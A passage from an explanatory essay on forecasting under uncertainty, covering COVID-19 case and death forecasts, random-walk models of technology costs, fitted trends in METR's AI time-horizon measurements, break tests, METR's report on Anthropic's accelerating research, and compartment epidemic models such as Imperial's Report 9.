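| 20 February | 1 March | 83,000 | 88,000 | 6.2% too low | 15% |
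| 1 March | 11 March | 112,000 | 127,000 | 12.1% too low | 31% |
| 11 March | 21 March | 210,000 | Just over 300,000 | About 30% too low | 58% |

Petropoulos and Makridakis wrote the paper before the final outcome was known.

In the first round, the method did much worse than assuming no change. From ten days of very fast growth, some of it due to laboratories catching up, it forecast a 21-fold rise, but the count rose about fourfold. Petropoulos and Makridakis suggest that Chinese restrictions slowed the virus and that the data may have been incomplete. The forecast was 388% too high, but percentages exaggerate this miss compared with the later ones, because a forecast can't be more than 100% too low. A forecast that was too low by the same factor of 4.9 would have had an error of 79%.

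The forecast errors in February and early March were small partly because most of a cumulative total is already known on the day of the forecast. The forecast missed 5,500 of about 13,000 new cases between 20 February and 1 March, and 15,400 of roughly 39,000 in the following round. The error in new cases, which determine the demand for hospital beds, was about 40% both times. The method extrapolated China's slowdown just as outbreaks took off in South Korea, Iran and Italy.

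All the outcomes that Petropoulos and Makridakis could check fell inside their 90% prediction intervals, but those intervals were extremely wide. The first ran from 38,000 to 534,000. In the third round, the point forecast was 83,000 and the upper limit was about 600,000. They also chose a model with a multiplicative trend, even where an additive one scored better on statistical criteria, because they thought it was safer to forecast too many cases than too few. That preference is reasonable for someone ordering hospital beds, but it makes the forecasts harder to interpret because readers can't tell how much of each number reflects caution.

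### Technologies as random walks

Forecasting from a fitted line assumes that each deviation is temporary, so the next observation should fall back towards the line. In technology, deviations may last. If engineers find an unusually good manufacturing method one year, costs stay lower, and later improvements start from the new level.

Farmer and Lafond (2016) built a forecasting method on this idea in *How predictable is technological progress?* They describe the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*:

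yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the log cost changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock nₜ with variance K². A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes estimates the drift as the total change divided by m. This estimate depends only on the first and last observations, because the yearly changes sum to the difference between them. To forecast h years ahead, the forecaster adds h times the estimated drift to the latest log cost.

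Two things then go wrong. The h future shocks accumulate, which contributes hK² to the variance of the error. The estimated drift also contains the average of m past shocks and so has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies that mistake by h, which contributes h²K²/m. Adding the two gives:

Variance of the forecast error = K² × (h + h²/m)

| Years ahead (h) | h + h²/m with 5 past steps | h + h²/m with 20 past steps |
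|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 |

A forecast of next year's cost is nearly as good with five past yearly steps as with twenty, but a forecast ten years ahead has twice the error variance with five. When the forecast horizon equals the length of the record, half of the error variance comes from uncertainty in the estimated drift.

Suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 10% of the cost. With five past steps, the 95% interval at ten years runs from the point forecast divided by 2.9 to the point forecast times 2.9. With twenty steps, the factor falls to 2.1. Usually the forecaster must estimate the size of the shocks from the same short record. If that estimate is also 0.1, the factors rise to 4.6 and 2.2, so having only five steps widens the interval much more than the first formula implies.

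Farmer and Lafond tested the method on records of 66 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment, and kept the 53 that showed a clear trend of improvement. For each technology, they made forecasts from successive past years, using only the five steps before each year, and compared them with what happened up to 20 years later. The errors grew with distance roughly as expected, but they were larger than independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond could account for them by letting neighbouring shocks resemble each other, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. After dividing each technology's errors by the size of its own shocks, they found similar error distributions across very different technologies. This is good evidence for the method, but only for technologies that kept improving and that someone thought worth recording, and a forecaster doesn't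 yet know whether a new technology will be one of them.

Extrapolating by date in this way generalises Moore's law, originally an observation about the number of components on a chip. The main alternative is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's was close behind because production usually grows exponentially. If cost is proportional to Q^(−b), where Q is cumulative production, and Q grows as e^(gt), then cost falls as e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with a rate of bg. The two rules give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes.

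In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared statistical forecasts of energy technology costs with the judgments of expert panels. The statistical forecasts were more accurate overall, although both methods underestimated progress for nearly every technology.

### METR's trend by fitting window

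A month-long project takes about 167 hours of full-time work. In METR's January 2026 table, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, has a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching 167 hours would require a 31-fold increase, or 4.97 doublings. The estimated time for those doublings depends on which models the AI analyst includes when fitting the line. The dates below count from Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025.

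| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Days to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 980 | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 | February 2027 |

All three rows use the same final measurement and the same straight line, and they differ by almost a year and a half.

For the fit since 2023, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts the date between May 2027 and February 2028. METR computes such intervals by resampling tasks and runs, so they show how much the slope might change with a different set of tasks. They don't include the future shocks in Farmer and Lafond's model, such as a laboratory discovering a better training method or failing to find the next one. In that model, these shocks account for about 60% of the variance of a forecast made 650 days ahead from a record of about 990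 days.

An analyst who fits the line to all the data since 2019 assumes that one process has driven progress throughout, and that the recent burst was luck or will be followed by slower years. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written soon after the January table appeared, argues that the burst is temporary. Reinforcement learning used very little computing power at first, so developers could scale it up quickly. Once it takes a sizable part of their computing budget, it can grow no faster than the budget does. The essay therefore predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 and a return to doubling every seven months. Even if the burst is temporary, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times higher than two years of doubling every seven months.

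Starting the line in 2024 means assuming the opposite, that newer training methods changed the pace for at least as long as the forecast lasts. Starting in 2023 is a compromise that includes GPT-4 and the quiet year after it but drops earlier models, which METR had not retested on its current tasks. The essay calls the two faster rates the trends for 2024–25 and for 2025 alone, but METR's table starts them in 2023 and 2024.

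A growth rate estimated over a short window is sensitive to where the window starts. According to the same table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and OpenAI's o3, released that April, had one of 121 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled every 113 days. If the window starts seven weeks later, with o3, the doubling time rises to 158 days. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before.

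The trend line from 2024 may be steep partly because of how horizons are measured. Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where small gains in ability produce large gains in minutes. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so every trend line that starts near there includes this stretch. The models of 2025 had already passed it, and the slower rates within that year are consistent with this explanation. If it is right, horizons measured in hours will grow more slowly than the 88.6-day doubling time implies.

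The next result did not settle the matter. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor, the slowest of the three lines put the horizon at about seven hours and the fastest at about nine and a half. METR estimated 12 hours, the figure that made Cotra doubt her forecast. That estimate was above all three projections, but its interval included them.

According to press accounts of the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, the doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days), and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long. OpenAI began releasing that model 283 days after Claude Opus 4.5 appeared. The trend lines fitted to data since 2019, 2023 and 2024 project horizons of 14, 24 and 49 hours for that date. A 40-hour week falls between the last two, closer to 49, and corresponds to a doubling every 97 days over those 283 days. So the return to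 a seven-month pace had not happened by the autumn, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, and "about a working week" is imprecise and comes without a stated success rate.

The 3.6-month estimate is also uncertain. With an interval proportionally as wide as METR's January one, it would range from about 90 to 135 days. ErnestScribbler's variations of less than 10% would give a narrower range of 99 to 121 days, but they test only the human task times, not the choice of window.

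That choice matters less now than it did in January, because the target is closer. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a one-month horizon of 167 hours takes only about two doublings. If each takes 110 days, a model with a one-month horizon would arrive in April 2027. It would arrive in March 2027 at January's fastest rate and in October 2027 at the slowest, a spread of seven months, down from seventeen.

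## Choosing between curves that fit the same early data

The analyst who forecast a one-month horizon in April 2027 and the ministry that projected 14,300 new cases both assumed that growth would stay exponential. That assumption matters little over two doublings but can determine the forecast over ten, because growth may slow as it nears a limit, or it may speed up. They have to choose a curve using data from a period when the candidate curves had hardly separated.

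### Three curves

Each of the main candidates is a rule for how fast a quantity y grows:

Exponential: dy/dt = ry

Logistic: dy/dt = ry(1 − y/L)

Superexponential: dy/dt = ry^(1+ε), with ε greater than 0

An exponential curve has a constant growth rate r. In a logistic curve, the growth rate falls steadily as y approaches a ceiling L, which for an epidemic is the number of people who will ever catch the virus. In *superexponential growth*, the doubling time gets shorter, and here each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−ε).

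Suppose that an epidemic starts with 100 cases, which at first double every three days.

| Day | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000,000 | Logistic, ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,600 | 1,598 | 1,576 |
| 18 | 6,400 | 6,360 | 6,021 |
| 24 | 25,600 | 24,963 | 20,398 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 92,897 | 50,618 |
| 36 | 409,600 | 290,600 | 80,392 |

A logistic curve falls below the exponential by a percentage roughly equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. It is 6% lower at 6% of the ceiling and 50% lower at half the ceiling. On day 18 all three columns agree to within 6%, which is less than the typical 7% error in the ministry's counts.

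The ministry also doesn't know the growth rate in advance, so the difference between the curves stays hidden for longer. If its statisticians fit an exponential to every sixth day of the last column up to day 24, they get a doubling time of 3.1 days and a curve that matches the data to within about 6%. By day 24 the epidemic has reached a fifth of its ceiling. Twelve days later, their curve gives 314,000 cases, while the true figure is 80,000.

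To estimate the ceiling, the statisticians would in effect plot the growth rate against the number of cases and extend the line until the growth rate reaches zero. On day 18 their data cover only the first 6% of that line, so a small error in the slope changes the estimated ceiling by hundreds of thousands of cases.

### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

Better data would not always help. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) studies S-shaped curves in general, including the logistic, and constructs one that grows exactly exponentially up to half its ceiling and slows only afterwards. Even an infinite number of perfect observations from the first half could not determine the ceiling. The logistic avoids this problem only because it assumes that the relative growth rate falls from the start, by an amount proportional to y. A real epidemic may not follow that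 rule, for instance if it spreads through several populations that react differently.

Even when growth is truly logistic, observations before the turning point, where absolute growth is fastest, help a lot in estimating the growth rate but provide almost no information about the ceiling. The reverse is true of later observations. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated outbreak as its data came in. Until the outbreak reached its real turning point, each fit placed that point close to the date of the forecast.

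Sandberg and colleagues' historical examples follow the same pattern. M. King Hubbert, a geologist, predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production rose. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 forecast that COVID-19 would peak that October, with 14.12 million infections in total. The count was at least ten times higher by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote. They had no complete set of COVID-19 forecasts, so the examples can't show how often such curves fail. Some of the forecasts also missed because a curve with one ceiling cannot produce a second wave.

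The most influential forecast of this type in 2020 came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington. On 26 March its researchers forecast deaths in every American state by fitting this curve to the cumulative death rate:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here p is the final death rate, β is the day on which deaths peak, α sets how sharply they rise, and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that tracks the accumulated area under a bell curve. Under this formula, daily deaths form a symmetric bell, falling as fast as they rose, so the final toll is always twice the total reached by the peak day. Most states had recorded few deaths when the forecast was made, and much of the information about the timing of the peak came from Wuhan, where deaths had peaked under an exceptionally strict lockdown.

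IHME's first forecast was 81,000 American COVID-19 deaths over four months, with a 95% interval of 38,000 to 162,000. In early April it lowered this to about 60,000 deaths by 4 August, with an interval of 31,000 to 127,000. The country passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April and 150,000 before the end of July. Daily deaths had climbed to their April peak in about a month but took more than two months to fall by three-quarters. The first interval contained the outcome, but the revised one missed it because some weeks of slowing deaths had made the fitted curve look more certain than it was.

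*Learning as we go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's 95% intervals for the next day's deaths in each state with the deaths that states reported. About 5% of the outcomes should have fallen outside the intervals, but on some days about 70% did. Later versions of the model had more outcomes inside their intervals, mainly because IHME had widened them, and the central forecasts did not improve. A misplaced ceiling cannot explain misses one day ahead. The intervals probably allowed too little for states' erratic reporting of deaths, and they also left out uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

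IHME might have done better with a model of how the virus spreads, but even that would not have given it a precise date for the peak. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) divided Spain's population into people who could catch the virus, people confined at home, the infected and the removed, and fitted the flows between these groups to Spanish data. While cases were still rising, they could not predict when the peak would come, or whether the lockdown was strict enough to bring one, even if growth had visibly slowed. When they repeated the exercise on error-free data generated by the same model, the possible paths still spread apart after a short time.

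A lockdown brings an epidemic's growth rate close to zero, where a tiny error in the estimate can change the forecast from decline to growth. A country with 5,000 new cases a day will have about 2,700 a day after sixty days if the growth rate is −1% a day, and about 9,100 if it is +1%. No ministry in April 2020 knew its growth rate that precisely. Castro and colleagues concluded that forecasters can responsibly give only probabilities for the different outcomes.

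### Building the slowdown into a forecast

A forecaster who can't predict the date of a peak can still take into account that a peak will come. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, add this expectation to any existing forecast with a single extra number, θ:

Adjusted forecast = original forecast × e^(−θ × sum of the original forecasts up to that date)

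The multiplier accounts for the shrinking number of people who can still catch the virus. Suppose a simple method forecasts 100, 200, 400 and 800 hospital admissions over the next four weeks, and θ is 0.0005. The adjusted forecasts are 95, 172, 282 and 378. The first week hardly changes and the fourth falls by more than half, because the correction grows with the running total of forecast admissions. To choose θ, the researchers find the value that would have minimized the squared errors of their past forecasts.

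The adjustment reduced the average error of three standard statistical methods that extend past patterns. For American COVID-19 hospital admissions from October 2020 to September 2023, the error fell by 10.2% overall and by 20.7% in the first Omicron wave. For influenza it fell by 19.5%. Longer-range forecasts improved most. For COVID-19, errors four weeks ahead fell by 11% to 15%, while errors one week ahead fell by at most 5.7% and rose by 2% for one method. The adjustment also improved the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *ensemble*, which combines many teams' forecasts into one, by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks.

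These are modest gains, and Gibson and colleagues measured them after the event. The method also would not have helped the ministry in February 2020. In their simulated epidemic, θ stays at zero until growth first begins to slow, because until then every correction would have made the past forecasts worse. The method uses data from one slowdown to predict the next, and AI forecasters have no completed wave of AI progress to use. They could borrow a value of θ from older technologies, but they would then be choosing the ceiling by analogy.

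### Is the time horizon growing superexponentially?

AI forecasters argue more about whether growth will speed up. The table starts from a 40-hour time horizon in September 2026 and a doubling time of 110 days. It shows three cases, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the same time, or 10% less. The percentages are only illustrative.

| Horizon | Each doubling 10% longer | Constant | Each doubling 10% shorter |
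|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | Late April 2027 | Mid-April 2027 | Early April 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | May 2028 | January 2028 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | September 2030 | May 2029 | July 2028 |

The client with the month-long project can ignore the dispute, but it matters to someone who thinks that automated coding requires a ten-year horizon, because the dates in the last row are more than two years apart. In the right-hand column, each doubling is shorter than the one before by a fixed share s, so the doublings add up to a finite time. If the first doubling takes D days, the first n doublings take D × [1 − (1 − s)^n]/s days. As n grows, this approaches D/s, or 1,100 days, so on this curve the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029.

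The AI Futures Project's forecasters have argued for superexponential growth, mainly because AI's horizon could become infinite. This would happen if AI ever became as reliable as people at tasks of every length, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. A person who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one, and that step takes fewer new skills than going from a one-hour task to a one-week task. AI may also speed up the research that improves it, and the trend has already become steeper once, around 2024.

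However, the steeper trend initially had little support. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR based its original suggestion of a faster pace, one doubling every three to five months, on six data points. The essay's explanation, that developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly only while it was cheap, implies a single burst of faster progress. METR's latest results don't show doubling times getting shorter either. Its January fit to models since 2024 gave 89 days, and the figure reported with the November update is about 110. Newsroom America describes the updated trend as still exponential. Comparing the two figures gives only weak evidence, because METR changed its tasks in between and the figures may cover different periods. The human analogy implies that doublings must eventually get easier, but not when, so the doubling time could stay constant until time horizons reach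 a month, a year or longer.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave both sides a prediction to test. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the jump in Anthropic's benchmark scores into 2.86 doublings in two months, which would raise the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 87. METR's tasks at the time could not measure a horizon that long. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the same jump implied an 80% horizon of about six hours, or six months of progress in two months, and called that the number to watch. The METR chart that Naam reproduces shows about four hours. If horizons double every four months, this is a little under four months of progress in two months, which is still fast but well short of Todd's prediction.

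Todd also gives reasons why one strong model might not change the trend. Its result could be a fluke. Anthropic had lagged on the ECI and may have caught up. Or the company may have made an unusually large jump in training compute, which he infers from a price about five times higher. Such a jump would bring future progress forward without making later progress faster.

Several curves fit METR's data about equally well. A Bayesian reanalysis of the January 2026 results, with GPT-5.2 as the newest model, estimated task difficulty and model ability together and fitted four shapes: a constant doubling time, two kinds of acceleration, and a curve that levels off. All four got a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the result, counted as 0 or 1) of 0.067. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit also differed too little to favor any one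 shape. Yet the levelling curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three always did eventually. For a horizon of 125 years, the constant doubling time gave a date about 1.7 years later than an even mix of the accelerating curves. Including older models, back to 2019, did not make the four shapes easier to distinguish.

The tie is partly a result of the method. The reanalysis lets each AI model sit above or below the trend, so a wrong trend hardly worsens its predictions for single tasks. The data include thousands of task results but only a dozen or two models, and only the models carry information about the curve. The measurements for the newest models are also the least certain, and METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, warns that they are very noisy. After four more doublings, the accelerating curve in the table would be 1.5 times as high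 as the exponential. By comparison, the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 13 times the bottom.

### How to test for a change of slope

If the data can't pick a curve, an analyst can ask something easier: has growth since some date been faster than before? The usual tool is a line with a bend in it:

y(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the logarithm of the horizon for a time horizon, and the score itself for the ECI, whose points already rise roughly in a straight line. Until the *break date* τ, y rises by b per year. Afterwards it rises by b + c per year, so the speed-up is (b + c)/b. If c is zero, the rate has not changed.

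Most of the difficulty comes from τ, the date of the bend. An analyst can apply a standard test if she names the date in advance, for example because a new training method came into use then. Usually, though, she looks at the chart first and puts the bend where it fits best. Some bend will improve the fit even when the true trend is straight, so the test needs a higher threshold. In an ordinary regression with plenty of data, the test statistic for a change in one coefficient must exceed about 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level. If the analyst has searched the middle 70% of the series for the best date, it must exceed about 8.7, according to tables by the econometrician Donald Andrews.

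With a dozen AI models, those tables are unreliable, and simulation is safer. The analyst generates a thousand straight-line series with the same release dates and scatter as the real data, finds the best-fitting bend in each, and records the speed-up. If 150 of them show a speed-up at least as large as the one in the real data, chance could easily have produced the real speed-up.

The size of the speed-up is just as sensitive to the date of the break. Anthropic's index sped up by a factor of either 1.86 or 4.28 around the release of Mythos Preview, depending on that date. *Over eight months of progress in two* converts these factors to doubling times of about 1.6 and 0.7 months.

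Soon after a break in the trend, there are few models from which to estimate the new slope. Suppose that an index rose by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, and that models typically score two points above or below the trend. With four models spread evenly over the year since the break, the standard error of the new slope is 2.7 points a year. If we treat the old slope and the scatter as known, the 95% interval for the new slope is about 1.5 to 2.5 times the old one. With only two models half a year apart, the interval is 0.9 to 3.1 times, which includes the possibility of no speed-up. The estimate is also sensitive to the last model's score. In the four-model example, a last score that is three points too high raises the estimated slope by 2.7 points a year.

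The newest model is the most likely to make progress look faster than it is. Analysts who plot only record-setting models choose the newest point because it is high, and those who follow one company may mistake its recovery from a weak year for faster progress across the field.

Analysts can also easily mistake a sudden jump for a bend in the curve. If a company makes one model much larger than usual, the scores of its models jump once and then keep rising at the old rate. An analyst needs scores from several models released after the jump to distinguish it from a faster trend.

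### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score rose 90% faster after a break in the trend in April 2024 than before it. It also finds that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. METR's own table shows a larger change, but that table compares separate straight lines over overlapping periods instead of fitting one line with a bend.

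Epoch AI considers the two findings consistent, and both fall in the period when reasoning models appeared. The timing matches only loosely, since OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the ECI break. Break dates estimated from so few models could easily be off by several months, so it is hard to rule any cause in or out. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* considers several possible causes of the bend in METR's data. Training on human feedback came too early, since the first such model dates from 2022. Having models write out intermediate steps fits better, though not exactly.

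Lewis's *General capability* argues that two measures with a bend in the same year may not be independent evidence, because benchmark designers choose their tasks in response to what models can do, and this could distort both measures in the same way. If designers in 2024 moved towards mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, where new training methods worked best, both lines would bend upwards even if AI had not sped up in general. The flat stretch that Fithian found in task difficulty would add to the bend in the horizon. Epoch AI's later comparison of curves is better evidence, because it scored them on data that had not been used to fit them, and a bend that merely fits noise tends to do badly on such a test. But it still used benchmarks, so it can't rule out the distortion that Lewis describes. The acceleration in test scores in 2024 is fairly well established, but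 it is unclear how much of it carried over to other work.

### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026 METR reported a second acceleration, this time inside one company. Its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic, where they examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. The Indian Express quotes their main result, that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On that index, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in 18 to 34 months at the old pace. Overall, METR's researchers think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

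METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had finished but not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had given 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because of the newer models. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves its own successors), data from public models alone would also fit a single jump in progress with Mythos Preview, with the old pace before and after it. The unreleased models are evidence against this because they come after the jump and continue to improve faster than the old trend.

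METR was right to include unreleased models, since it wanted to know how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and using release dates would only have added delays. But the comparison is fair only if unreleased models are included for the earlier period too. According to The Indian Express, METR also identified one from 2022. A high score near the start of the series makes the earlier slope flatter and the speed-up larger, while a low score does the opposite. Readers of the public report have little chance to check such choices. Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies more with the choice of method than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests.

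The estimated speed-up depends on the earlier pace as much as the recent one. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, just before the break that Epoch AI found, so the new speed-up would come on top of the old one. The two factors can't simply be multiplied, because Epoch AI tracked the best model from any company. METR also warns, according to Infobae, that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the earlier slope were a fifth higher, the speed-up would fall from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.6.

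The choice of curve can affect whether a company is judged to have crossed a safety threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy as twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up includes values on both sides of the threshold. A company that had to use its fastest earlier period as the baseline would also get a lower speed-up than one that could use an average.

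### AI's own contribution, or more of everything else

A break test can show that progress sped up, but not why. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though Infobae stresses that METR calls this number very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, a rise from 1 to 1.7. METR says more cautiously that AI probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes played a large part when it began in late 2025.

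METR gives two main reasons for attributing the faster pace to AI. It is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, which would be the most obvious alternative explanation. Interviews and surveys are also consistent with AI having doubled the pace. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said they worked about 12 times as productively, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into them, and a faster programmer doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

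Outsiders can't weigh the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR adds that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine that evidence into one picture. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them on commercial grounds and because explaining what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. The 80% therefore remains the judgment of a small group of people who saw the evidence, though there may be good reason to withhold it.

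Imas and Garicano, the economists Naam cites, find that growing inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration instead. In a simple case, half of all progress comes from training compute and half from research, and progress in each half is proportional to the growth of what the company puts into it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate while the research budget starts to grow twice as fast, overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast, with no help from AI.

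METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on researchers, experiments, data and the practice tasks that reinforcement learning needs. Part of the disagreement could be about how to classify spending on AI agents. An economist may count it as one more input that money buys, while METR may count the same agents as AI speeding up research.

If growing budgets are causing the speedup, progress should slow when budget growth slows, and companies with similar budget growth should speed up by similar amounts even if their researchers use AI less. If AI is the cause, the pace should depend on how good the agents are, and it could keep rising on a flat budget. METR saw data on Anthropic's headcount and its spending on AI agents, but outsiders can't rerun the comparison with the figures Anthropic has allowed METR to publish.

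## Building a mechanism into the forecast

METR and the economists can't use a trend line to settle what is speeding up Anthropic, because it doesn't represent causes. The ministry has a similar problem if it is considering closing schools. All its case counts come from weeks when the schools were open, so no curve fitted to those counts can show what closing the schools would do. To estimate that, the ministry needs a *causal model*, a set of equations for the process that produces the cases.

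A causal model has more parts than a trend line, and each part adds error. If a result is the product of three independent quantities, each uncertain by a factor of two, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 3.3. The extra parts are worth having when forecasters can measure each one separately, instead of adjusting them all together until the total fits, and when the future will differ from the past in a known way. Otherwise, a simple trend will often do better.

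### An epidemic in a town of one million

Epidemiologists often use a *compartment model*, which sorts the population into groups and has an equation for the flow between them. In a common version for diseases like COVID-19, S people are susceptible, E are exposed (infected but not yet infectious), I are infectious, and Z are removed, because they have recovered or died. In a population of N:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

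dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dZ/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Only a share S/N of people are susceptible, so the I infectious people cause βSI/N new infections a day. People stay exposed for 1/σ days on average and infectious for 1/γ days. The reproduction number at the start, when nobody is immune, is R₀ = β/γ.

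Suppose that people are exposed for 4 days and infectious for 2.5, and that R₀ is 2.4. Then β is 2.4 / 2.5 = 0.96. If 1,000 people in a town of a million are infectious on day 0, they infect 0.96 × 0.999 × 1,000 = 959 others by day 1, while 400 of them recover. By day 2, a quarter of the 959 have become infectious too. Repeating the calculation once a day gives:

| Day | Susceptible | Exposed | Infectious | Removed | Current reproduction number |
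|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 989,300 | 4,600 | 2,000 | 4,100 | 2.37 |
| 20 | 947,500 | 21,100 | 9,400 | 22,000 | 2.27 |
| 30 | 785,000 | 78,100 | 37,300 | 99,500 | 1.88 |
| 40 | 434,900 | 143,000 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 192,400 | 80,100 | 63,200 | 664,300 | 0.46 |
| 60 | 128,000 | 21,700 | 20,000 | 830,200 | 0.31 |
| End | 111,000 | 0 | 0 | 889,000 | 0.27 |

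Between days 10 and 20, the number of infectious people doubles every 4.5 days. An exponential curve fitted to those days would predict more than four million infectious people by day 60, in a town of one million. In the compartment model, growth stops by itself when fewer than 1 in 2.4 people are still susceptible, which happens just after day 40. The virus still infects another 300,000 people after that, because so many are infectious at the peak.

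The ceiling here comes from the size of the town and from R₀, which epidemiologists can estimate while the epidemic is still small. A logistic curve fitted to case counts can't provide a ceiling that early.

### Imperial's Report 9

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) applied the same logic in much more detail in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Imperial College's ninth report, published on 16 March. They adapted a simulation built for influenza planning, in which individuals live in households, go to school or work, and meet others in the community. In the simulation, about a third of transmission happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere.

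The team set R₀ at 2.4 and the mean generation interval at 6.5 days. They assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die and 4.4% would need hospital care, with 30% of those patients needing critical care. If nobody changed their behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. A rough check of the British figure, multiplying 81% of 65 million people by 0.9%, gives about 470,000. The town above has a higher share of infections, 89%, because its residents all mix evenly.

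The simulation was most useful for comparing policies that no country had yet tried for long. Under *mitigation*, the government slows the epidemic but lets immunity build up. The best mitigation package isolated the sick, quarantined their households and kept people over 70 away from others. It cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds and deaths by half. That still left about 250,000 British deaths and eight times as many critical patients as hospitals could take. When the team added school closures to this package, deaths fell by only 29% instead of 49%. Fewer people were infected during the three months of restrictions, so more were still susceptible when the restrictions ended, and a larger wave followed.

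*Suppression* aims to bring the reproduction number below 1 and keep it there. In these runs for Great Britain, distancing (and school closure, where included) begins when hospitals diagnose more than 100 critical-care cases in a week and stops when the weekly count falls to 25.

| Policy | Deaths in two years | Peak critical-care beds | Time with distancing in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | 180,000 | – |
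| Isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone | 87,000 | 11,000 | 83% |
| Isolation, distancing, closed schools and universities | 19,000 | 2,000 | 88% |
| All of these measures | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |

Great Britain could provide about 5,000 critical-care beds, so only the last two policies kept demand within capacity. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. They warned that it might have to last 18 months or more, until a vaccine was available, and that nobody knew whether it could work for that long.

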